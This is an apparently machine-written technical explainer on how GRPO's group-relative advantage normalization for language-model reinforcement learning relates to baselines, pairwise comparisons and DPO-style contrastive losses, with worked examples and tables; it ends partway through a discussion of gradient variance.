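# Group-relative advantage normalization in GRPO as a hidden comparison objective

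## What does GRPO do with the scores of a group of answers?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training large language models. For each training question, the model writes several answers, a grading procedure scores them, and the update makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics. GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which consists of competition problems. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, and researchers have developed many variants of the method.

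Before using an answer's score in the update, GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A correct answer therefore counts for more when most of the model's other attempts at the question failed. Each answer's weight depends on the other answers in its group, even though no one compares two answers and labels one as better.

### One training step

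A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters.

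At the start of a step, the current model independently generates $G$ answers, $o_1,\dots,o_G$, to a question $q$. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, while *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system built on GRPO, used 16.

Then comes grading. In the setting that matters most here the grader is an automatic checker that returns a *verifiable reward*, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For mathematics the checker may compare final answers, and for code it may run tests, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain. It grades each answer on its own, without reference to the others. (The original experiments were different on this point. Shao and colleagues scored answers with a trained reward model, a neural network that outputs a number, although they built its training data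 from rule-based judgements of correctness.)

With the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ in hand, GRPO computes an *advantage* for each answer:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers to a question are correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the mean reward is 0.25. With $k$ correct answers in a group of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, here $\sqrt{12}/8\approx0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each incorrect one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The two correct answers have a total upward weight of 3.46, and the six incorrect ones have an equal total downward weight. The totals balance in every group because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

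Standardizing removes the units of the reward, so the eight advantages stay the same if a correct answer gets +1 and an incorrect one −1, as in *DAPO*. When all answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the formula gives 0/0. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines the result as zero, while *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training a model that uses tools, adds a small constant to the denominator. Both methods make every advantage in the group zero, so the group gives no reward signal.

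The constants also depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun divide by $G$ inside the standard deviation, as in the figures above, but PyTorch's function divides by $G-1$ by default. For the eight-answer group, the default gives a standard deviation of 0.463 instead of 0.433, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. At a fixed group size, this multiplies every advantage by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, which acts like a slightly smaller learning rate.

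Finally, GRPO assigns the answer's advantage to every token in it. A wrong solution may contain nine correct lines and one mistake, but every token still gets −0.58. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, but when a checker grades the answers, GRPO usually uses a single score at the end of each answer.

### What the update does with an advantage

The natural goal of training is a high expected reward. With 0/1 rewards the expected reward on a question is simply the *success rate* $p$, the probability that the current model answers it correctly. To raise it by gradient ascent one needs its derivative with respect to $\theta$, and a checker offers nothing to differentiate. Policy-gradient methods get round this. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard result from the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

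$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so we can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled answer, we find the parameter change that would make it more probable and move in that direction in proportion to the answer's reward. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which dates from 1992.

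Used raw, it is noisy. With 0/1 rewards a wrong answer contributes nothing at all, and which right answers happen to turn up decides the step. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, some estimate of the reward to expect on this question:

$$(r(o)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$$

Subtracting the baseline $b$ does not change the expected gradient as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer it is applied to. Because probabilities sum to 1, the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all answers is $\sum\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\sum\nabla\pi=\nabla 1=0$, and multiplying by $b$ still gives an average of zero. A good baseline reduces the gradient estimate's variance.

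Subtracting a baseline also changes the signs of the weights. With a baseline of 0.25, a wrong answer's weight drops from zero to −0.25, so the update pushes its probability down. The oldest policy-gradient method, once it has a baseline, therefore already raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. This pattern makes GRPO look like a contest between the two, but by itself it isn't evidence that the objective has changed.

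### From a learned critic to a group mean

GRPO takes most of its method from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, called the critic or value function. When PPO is applied to text, the critic reads the question and the answer so far and predicts the reward that will follow. The advantage at a token measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted at that token, so different tokens in one answer can have different advantages.

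For language models, this takes a lot of memory and compute because the critic is typically about as large as the policy. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) count up to four models that PPO has to load at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and the reward model. Shao and colleagues also object that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that researchers have not settled on good practice for turning a language model into a value function.

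GRPO samples $G$ answers to the same question and uses their mean reward to estimate the expected reward on that question. This removes the need to train and store a value network, but it requires extra sampling and does not distinguish between the tokens of an answer.

### The full objective

Shao and colleagues write the quantity that GRPO maximizes at each step as follows, in lightly simplified notation:

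$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

The expectation is over training questions and groups of answers generated by the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model as it was at sampling time.

The *probability ratio* $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new model's probability for token $t$ of answer $i$, divided by the old model's probability for that token. It starts at 1 and changes as training updates the parameters. It lets a trainer take several gradient steps on one batch of answers, even though after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that generated them.

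*Clipping* limits that drift. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a common setting, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once that probability is 20% above its old value. For a token with a negative advantage, the limit is a fall of 20%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only in the direction the advantage favors. If the probability has moved the other way, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pushes it back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Language models may need clipping less, since Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected their loss less than 5% of the time and that turning it off did no visible harm.

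The *KL penalty* $\beta D_{i,t}$ discourages the model from moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) For each token, $D_{i,t}$ equals $x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. PPO-style training usually subtracts its penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it directly in the loss, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation. The original value of $\beta$ was 0.04. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and *AgentMath* drops it too.

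The last part is the *length normalization* $1/|o_i|$, which averages over an answer's tokens instead of summing over them, so a token in a long answer weighs less than one in a short answer.

Much of this falls away in the simplest case. Shao and colleagues made a single update per batch, which is also the default in TRL, an open-source training library, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Every ratio is then exactly 1 and clipping never acts. (*DAPO*, by contrast, takes 16 gradient steps per batch.) Setting $\beta$ to zero and leaving the length factor aside as well, the gradient for one group is

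$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

This is REINFORCE with $(r_i-b)$ replaced by $(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{std}$, so anything new about how GRPO uses rewards must come from the subtraction or the division.

### The subtraction is old, the division is not

The subtraction looks slightly suspect at first. A baseline must not depend on the answer it is applied to, and the group mean includes that answer's own reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model training, avoids the problem by comparing each answer with the average of the *other* answers:

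$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The two turn out to be nearly the same thing. The rewards in the group add up to $r_i+(G-1)b_i$, so the group mean is that sum divided by $G$, and subtracting it from $r_i$ gives

$$r_i-\operatorname{mean}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

For a correct answer in the eight-answer group, one of the other seven is correct, so RLOO gives $1-1/7\approx0.857$, and seven eighths of that is 0.75. For an incorrect answer, two of the other seven are correct, so RLOO gives $-2/7\approx-0.286$, and seven eighths of that is −0.25.

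| Weight on an answer (2 of 8 correct) | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus mean of the other seven (RLOO) | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, standard deviation with $G$ | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, standard deviation with $G-1$ | +1.62 | −0.54 |

The factor $(G-1)/G$ is the same for every answer to every question, so it only rescales the learning rate. Mean-centring alone still follows the gradient of the success rate, but its steps are one eighth shorter when $G=8$.

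Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage within a group by the same positive number, so correct and incorrect answers keep their weights relative to each other. The multiplier varies across groups because the standard deviation is 0.331 when one of eight answers is correct, 0.433 when two are, and 0.5 when four are. The division therefore changes how much each question counts relative to the others, and no single learning rate can reproduce that effect. Vojnovic and Yun observe that shifting rewards by a baseline is standard in reinforcement learning while rescaling them is less common. Bay and Yearick call the division the only step that changes the objective. Dr. GRPO, a well-known variant, omits both the division and the length normalization, and TRL lets users switch the division off.

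### Where preferences come in

The suspicion that GRPO is secretly a comparison method comes from a neighbouring field, preference learning. There the raw data are pairs: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and labels one $y_+$, preferred, and the other $y_-$, rejected. The Bradley–Terry model turns such labels into scores. It assumes that every answer has a score $r$ and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

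$$P(y_+\text{ preferred to }y_-)=\sigma\big(r(y_+)-r(y_-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of one gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training a reward model this way means choosing scores that make the observed labels probable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the labelled pairs directly. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, and the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary.

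Subtracting the group mean therefore makes sense when the scores come from such a model, because it removes the arbitrary zero point. Shao and colleagues similarly remark that group-relative advantages suit reward models because those models typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Hugging Face repeats the point in explaining the formula.

A checker doesn't have this problem, because its 1 means "correct" on every question, and the pipeline uses no labelled pairs. But GRPO still centres and rescales the scores, which reintroduces a comparison between answers. A correct answer gets +1.73 in a group with two successes and only +0.38 in a group with seven, although the checker gave it the same 1 both times. The comparison is hidden in the sense that it comes from the arithmetic rather than from preference data.

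It is harder to say whether this amounts to a comparison *objective*, and the formula for $J(\theta)$ gives little help. At the start of each training step every ratio equals 1, so each answer contributes its own advantage, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. Leaving out the KL penalty, $J$ is then exactly zero, whether the model solves 2% of its questions or 98%. The value of $J$ therefore can't measure progress over training. GRPO uses only the gradient, and it computes a new $J$ from new samples at every step. REINFORCE with a proper baseline is known to perform gradient ascent on the success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation might keep the success rate as the objective but stretch its scale, or it might replace it with a contrastive objective like DPO's.

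## How do right-or-wrong scores become comparisons between answers?

A mean and a standard deviation don't look like comparisons between answers, but both reduce to differences between pairs of rewards. Subtracting the group mean from $r_i$ gives the average of $r_i-r_j$ over every answer $j$ in the group. The variance is half the average squared difference between two rewards from the group. Vojnovic and Yun put the two facts together and write the advantage as

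$$A_i=\frac{\frac1G\sum_{j}(r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{m}(r_j-r_m)^2}}$$

In the group with two correct answers out of eight, a correct answer scores 1 higher than six others and ties with the rest, so its numerator is 6/8. An incorrect answer scores 1 lower than two others, so its numerator is −2/8. Of the 64 ordered pairs, 24 have different rewards, so the variance is $24/128=0.1875$ and the denominator is its square root, 0.433, as before.

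Since the formula contains only differences, adding a constant to every reward in the group changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by a positive number $a$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $a$, which cancels. GRPO standardizes each group separately, so these constants can vary from question to question. A trainer who gives ten points for a hard problem and one point for an easy problem gets the same updates as one who gives one point for both. Little is lost when rewards are right-or-wrong, because each question has only one gap between scores, but the invariance can affect which answers training favours when rewards are graded.

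In software, the scale invariance is slightly imperfect. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module*, part of a training library, adds $10^{-6}$ to the standard deviation by default to avoid dividing by zero. With a standard deviation of 0.433, this changes the advantages by about two parts in a million. It would matter only if the rewards were about as small as the added constant.

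### Two advantages per group

With 0/1 rewards and $k$ correct answers, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Every correct answer then has the same advantage, and so does every incorrect one:

$$A_+=\frac{1-k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_-=\frac{-k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

For groups of eight this gives:

| Correct answers ($k$) | Standard deviation | Each correct answer | Each incorrect answer | Total upward weight |
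|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

A lone success gets seven times the weight of each success in a group with seven of them. The same rule applies to failures, so a single wrong answer among seven right ones gets −2.65. The last column shows the total upward weight, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, which is largest when the group splits evenly. Rare outcomes get large individual weights, but their total is smaller because there are few of them.

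Groups of two are a special case, and the result there holds for any rewards, graded or not. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards, so the first answer's centred reward is $(r_1-r_2)/2$. The standard deviation is $|r_1-r_2|/2$. Dividing one by the other leaves only the sign:

$$A_1=\operatorname{sign}(r_1-r_2),\qquad A_2=-A_1$$

In a group of two answers, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. The advantages show which answer scored higher but not by how much, which is the kind of information a person gives by picking the better of two answers. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's reward term then matches, up to constants, the preference term in Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a method that trains on pairwise preferences by treating them as a two-player game. This result assumes that one of the two answers always wins. With right-or-wrong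 scores, two answers tie with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer is right. This probability is never below 0.5, and both answers in a tied pair get an advantage of zero.

### The update as right minus wrong

The two-valued advantages lead to a compact formula for the whole update. Let $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ be the parameter direction that makes answer $o_i$ more probable. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average of these gradients over the correct answers, and $\bar s_-$ for the average over the incorrect ones. Bay and Yearick prove what they call the *group-standard-deviation identity*. For any mixed group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect answers,

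$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i s_i=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The proof takes one line of algebra. The gradients of the correct answers add up to $k\bar s_+$ and those of the incorrect answers to $(G-k)\bar s_-$, so

$$g=\frac1G\left[\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;k\,\bar s_+-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;(G-k)\,\bar s_-\right]=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

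Mean-centring alone gives an update of $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes one factor of $\sigma$, which leaves an update proportional to $\sigma$. In the two-of-eight group, the coefficient is 0.1875 without the division and 0.433 with it.

The direction $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is the same in both cases, so within a single group the contrast between right and wrong answers comes entirely from subtracting the mean.

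Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, make a closely related point about mean-centred updates with any kind of reward. Using the leave-one-out baseline, they show that the update for a group equals the average, over all pairs of answers, of

$$\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(r_i-r_j)$$

Each pair of answers shifts probability from the lower-scoring answer towards the higher-scoring one, in proportion to the difference in their scores. Tied pairs have no effect, so with 0/1 rewards only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer contribute. Statisticians call an average of this form over pairs a U-statistic, and the sample variance is another example.

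The expected value of this pairwise average equals the gradient of the expected reward, so one can write a plain policy gradient as a sum of pairwise comparisons without changing what it maximizes. Zhou and colleagues also find that as the group grows, the estimate becomes as accurate as one whose baseline is the true expected reward on the question. They treat the remaining difference as negligible at DeepSeek's group size of 64. On this account, the other answers are used to estimate how well the model usually does, and the comparison is a by-product of that estimate.

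### What the identity assumes

The identity is exact, but only for a simplified update.

The identity requires binary rewards and probability ratios equal to 1. The ratios stay at 1 throughout training only with one update per batch. With several updates, each token's gradient is multiplied by its own ratio and clipping zeroes the gradient for some tokens, so the correct answers no longer share a single weight. The identity also omits the KL penalty, whose gradient does not depend on which answers were right.

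The term $s_i$ is the gradient of a whole answer's log-probability, summed over its tokens. With GRPO's length normalization, the algebra still works if $s_i/|o_i|$ replaces $s_i$ throughout.

Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update, which is true in their simplest example, a one-parameter model where the contrast $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of the contrast varies from group to group, so it also affects the length of the update. For example, if a group has four correct answers instead of one, $\bar s_+$ averages four gradients, and some of their individual quirks cancel out.

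Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) prove in *GOPO* that the noise in a group's update depends on the group size and the average squared advantage, assuming that the random parts of different answers' gradients are uncorrelated and equally large. Standardizing makes that average exactly 1 in every mixed group. Under these assumptions, the update from a group with one right answer out of eight is as noisy as the update from an evenly split group of eight, but the coefficient on its right-minus-wrong contrast, $\sigma$, is a third smaller (0.331 against 0.5). It therefore seems safer to read $\sigma$ as the strength of the signal than as the size of the step.

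### What sort of ranking is it?

Descriptions of GRPO often refer to ranking. *COPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of the method, describes the direction of the update as "determined by the relative ranking of rewards within the group". This is correct for right-or-wrong rewards, although they give a group at most two ranks.

Right-or-wrong scores divide the answers in a group into only two tiers. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. If two answers are correct, 12 of those pairs rank a correct answer above an incorrect one, and the other 16 are ties. A careful derivation and a lucky guess get the same advantage if they reach the same final answer, and a nearly correct answer gets the same advantage as a nonsensical one. The 12 rankings also contain no more information than the eight scores used to derive them.

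GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same question. An answer with an advantage of +2.65 on one question needn't be better in any sense than an answer with +0.38 on another. The first has a larger advantage because fewer of the other answers to its question were right.

Because GRPO with a checker gives each answer a single score, its ranking is always consistent. If A scores above B and B scores above C, then A scores above C. People who compare answers two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so methods that learn from human preferences have to handle contradictory labels.

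With graded rewards and more than two answers, GRPO's advantages depend on more than how the answers rank. Suppose three answers score 1, 0.9 and 0. Their advantages are +0.82, +0.59 and −1.41. If the middle answer scores 0.1 instead, the order is the same but the advantages become +1.41, −0.59 and −0.82. The update now makes the middle answer less probable instead of more probable. The advantages change because they are standardized scores, which keep the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Ranking alone determines them only when there is just one gap, as with two answers or two reward values.

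Choi and colleagues' method, GOPO, does use ranks. It gives the best answer in a group an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. In the three-answer example, the advantages are +2, 0 and −2 whether the middle answer scores 0.9 or 0.1. They discard the gaps between scores because reward models learn from pairwise preferences, so the scores are more reliable for ordering answers than for measuring how much better one is than another. When they trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with eight answers per prompt, GOPO reached higher rewards than GRPO on summarization and chat. On summarization with the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO had matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. GOPO would have had little to gain if GRPO already used ranks. It would work poorly with a right-or-wrong checker, though, because evenly spaced ranks would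 give different advantages to answers with the same score.

The analysis so far assumes that the checker grades each answer independently. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an answer's reward also depends on the rest of its group, as it does in some training schemes that add a bonus for answers that differ from the others. Subtracting the group mean is then no longer harmless, because an answer that raises the others' rewards also raises the mean and so lowers its own advantage. In expectation, GRPO therefore trains each answer to beat the others in a zero-sum contest.

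The effect is clearest with two answers. Both earn the same bonus for differing from each other, so the bonus cancels in $r_1-r_2$ and GRPO can't respond to it. Gao and colleagues saw this when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions. With groups of two, mean-centring without the division drove the model to the majority answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49.

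### Groups that agree

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a *unanimous group*, one whose answers are all right or all wrong, gives no reward signal, though any KL penalty still applies. By contrast, plain REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.25 would give each of eight correct answers a weight of +0.75.

If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the $G$ attempts are independent, the chance of a unanimous group is

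$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same score is under 1% when $p=0.5$, 43% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 66% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95. Larger groups reduce this chance, except on questions that the model always or never gets right.

How common unanimous groups are in practice depends on the mix of questions. Bay and Yearick estimated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that comes with the success rate of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 attempts at each problem. Applying the formula to those success rates gives these shares of unanimous groups:

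| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups (formula) | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

As a check, they drew groups directly from the 64 recorded attempts and got 43% for groups of eight and 30% for groups of sixteen.

They also call 11.2% of the problems irreducibly silent, because the model solved them in either none or all of its 64 attempts. "Irreducibly" is slightly too strong, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 64 attempts more often than not, so some of those problems would eventually produce a mixed group. The more important limitation is that the figures describe one fixed model, whereas training changes $p$.

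*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports measurements from a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups with no variation in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. The formula predicts such a rise as a model masters more of its training questions and their groups become all-correct. Bay and Yearick saw a similar rise in a simulation of 6,000 questions, where the formula tracked the share of unanimous groups almost perfectly. But each simulated question had a single adjustable parameter and independent attempts, so the agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic.

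*DAPO* deals with the problem by *dynamic sampling*, which keeps generating groups and discarding the unanimous ones until the batch is full of mixed groups. The aim is to reduce noise, because when more groups are unanimous, fewer questions contribute to each update and the gradient estimate becomes less reliable. Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change in the system. It was the last of five changes, so the gain may depend on the four before it.

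The method requires extra generation. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it sampled 3.5 times as much as standard GRPO. *DAPO* argues that a few very long answers usually dominate generation time anyway, and reports that training reached the same performance sooner. ModelScope's library offers an option that takes less compute, which skips groups whose standard deviation is at or below a chosen threshold.

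Discarding groups whose answers all get the same score removes nothing GRPO would have used, but it changes which questions fill the batch, and so the balance of easy and hard questions in training.

With mean-centring alone, ignoring unanimous groups doesn't bias the method, even though the model learns nothing from a group of eight successes. The leave-one-out estimator also gives zero for every unanimous group, and its average over all possible groups is still the exact gradient of the success rate. The contributions from mixed groups are large enough to make up for the zeros.

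### Answers that begin the same way

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, but the comparison can also apply to part of an answer, because answers to the same question often start with the same words. The model's probability for each token in a shared opening depends only on the question and the tokens before it, so the gradient for that token is the same in every answer with that opening. The update therefore multiplies that gradient by the sum of those answers' advantages.

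When several answers share an opening, the sign of the net weight on that opening depends on whether those answers succeed more or less often than the group as a whole. In the two-of-eight group, the overall success rate is one in four. If five answers share an opening and only one of them is correct, the net weight is $1.73-4\times0.58\approx-0.58$, so the update makes the opening less probable, even though one of the two correct answers uses it. If three answers share it and one is correct, the net weight is about +0.58. If four share it and one is correct, the net weight is zero.

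Sullivan and Koller (2026) formalize this observation in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer, usually after training on step-by-step human labels. Theirs needs no such labels. It scores each shared stretch of text by the mean final reward of the answers that contain it and agree on everything before it. They prove that GRPO's loss with one score per answer equals the loss with these step scores. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token in the group, as in *DAPO*. The original GRPO loss divides by each answer's length, so a shorter answer would count for more on the shared tokens.

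The two losses are equal and the step scores are averages of the same final grades, so the theorem describes the existing update without adding information to it. It shows that GRPO does not treat all parts of an answer alike. An opening that all the answers share gets a net weight of exactly zero, and the update falls on the places where right and wrong answers diverge. The group-standard-deviation identity likewise shows that, summed over the group, a shared opening gains probability if it is more common among the correct answers than among the incorrect ones.

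Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems and checked each group of answers for shared openings. With six answers per group, 99.8% of 6,700 groups had one, and with 36 answers, all 1,100 groups did. These figures count a group even if only the first few tokens match, so they don't show how much of a typical answer is shared. The shared proportion rose sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off.

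Sullivan and Koller regard part of this behaviour as a flaw. In their example, six answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33 against 0.42 for the group, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22, even though the highest-scoring answer starts with it. The penalty applies three times, once for each answer that contains the opening. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides the weight on each token by the number of answers that share it.

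They first tested the remedy on an artificial task in which a small language model chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, the other paths with the same opening earned a negative reward, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. The gap between the methods was largest when the seven other paths that shared the best path's first move each earned −1. In that setting, λ-GRPO took the best path 75% of the time over the last 50 training steps, averaged across five runs, while standard GRPO never took it.

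Whether that makes the multiplier a defect is debatable. An opening that usually leads to failure lowers the current model's success rate, so a method that raises the success rate step by step should avoid it. The number of answers that share an opening also reflects how probable the opening is, which the true gradient takes into account. Dividing by that number departs from the true gradient, but it may help for the same reason that other forms of extra exploration do.

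The evidence from real mathematics benchmarks is favourable but modest. Sullivan and Koller trained two small models with and without a KL penalty, and λ-GRPO beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across five benchmarks. Many of the differences are within the reported uncertainty. Without the penalty, one model's gain on AIME 2024 was one problem out of 30. The same model improved more clearly on two larger benchmarks, scoring 53.5% with λ-GRPO and 44.4% with standard GRPO on OlympiadBench, and 84.6% and 76.6% respectively on MATH-500.

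## Is this the same kind of loss as DPO's?

GRPO treats correct and incorrect answers much as DPO treats preferred and rejected ones, so several researchers have described GRPO as a contrastive method, and some have called it DPO in disguise.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argues that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards is a weighted contrastive loss. The weights are GRPO's advantages, with the model's true success rate $p$ in place of the share $k/G$ of correct answers in the group. At $p=0.1$, a correct answer gets a weight of 3 and an incorrect one gets a weight of 1/3 in the opposite direction. At $p=0.9$, these weights are swapped. Mroueh calls the loss "adaptive" because it mainly reinforces successes while the model is weak and mainly penalizes failures once it is strong.

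That description holds only for single answers. The total weight on successes still equals the total weight on failures. For example, at $p=0.1$ each success has nine times the weight of a failure, but successes are nine times rarer.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, make the bolder claim. The subtitle of their paper, which they revised in January 2026, is *Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*. They call a loss contrastive if training on it raises the token probabilities of positive examples and lowers those of negative examples, each with some coefficient. The definition leaves the coefficients open. They then rewrite GRPO's objective for a group with $k$ correct answers as

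$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left[\frac1k\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}u_i-\frac1{G-k}\sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}}u_j\right]$$

where $u_i$ is answer $i$'s clipped probability ratio, averaged over its tokens. (Bay and Yearick's identity gives the corresponding gradient.) GRPO thus sets $k$ positive examples against $G-k$ negative ones, while DPO sets one against one. With two answers per group, GRPO also sets one against one, and Wu and colleagues call this version 2-GRPO. In their training runs it performed about as well as groups of sixteen.

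They conclude that a group is useful mainly because it supplies contrasts, and that estimating the expected reward accurately matters less. Zhou and colleagues' analysis suggested instead that the comparison is a by-product of the estimate.

### Does pairing reduce noise?

Wu and colleagues explain the benefit of contrast with a *control variate*, a second random quantity that one subtracts from a noisy quantity because the two tend to err in the same direction. Let $g_+$ be the gradient from a correct answer and $g_-$ the gradient from an incorrect one. For any coefficient $c$,

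$$\operatorname{Var}(g_+-c\,g_-)=\operatorname{Var}(g_+)+c^2\operatorname{Var}(g_-)-2c\operatorname{Cov}(g_+,g_-)$$

Setting $c = \operatorname{Cov}(g_+,g_-)/\operatorname{Var}(g_-)$ minimizes the variance, leaving $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(g_+)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two gradients. If the correlation were 0.6, this would remove 36% of the variance.

The argument holds only if the correlation is positive and $c$ is suitable. Wu and colleagues do not report measuring the correlation, and GRPO fixes $c$ at 1 by giving the two averages equal weight. With $c = 1$ and equally variable gradients, subtracting one gradient from the other reduces the variance only when the correlation exceeds 0.5.

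There are reasons to doubt that it does. The model generates its answers independently, so for a given question, which correct answer turns up has no bearing on which incorrect answer turns up. Their covariance is zero. Differences between questions could still produce a correlation across a whole batch, but probably not a positive one. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the expected gradients of a correct and an incorrect answer's log-probability. Over all answers to a question these gradients average to zero, so

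$$p\,\mu_++(1-p)\,\mu_-=0$$

and $\mu_-$ points in exactly the opposite direction from $\mu_+$. (Length normalization breaks this equation, though not the independence.)
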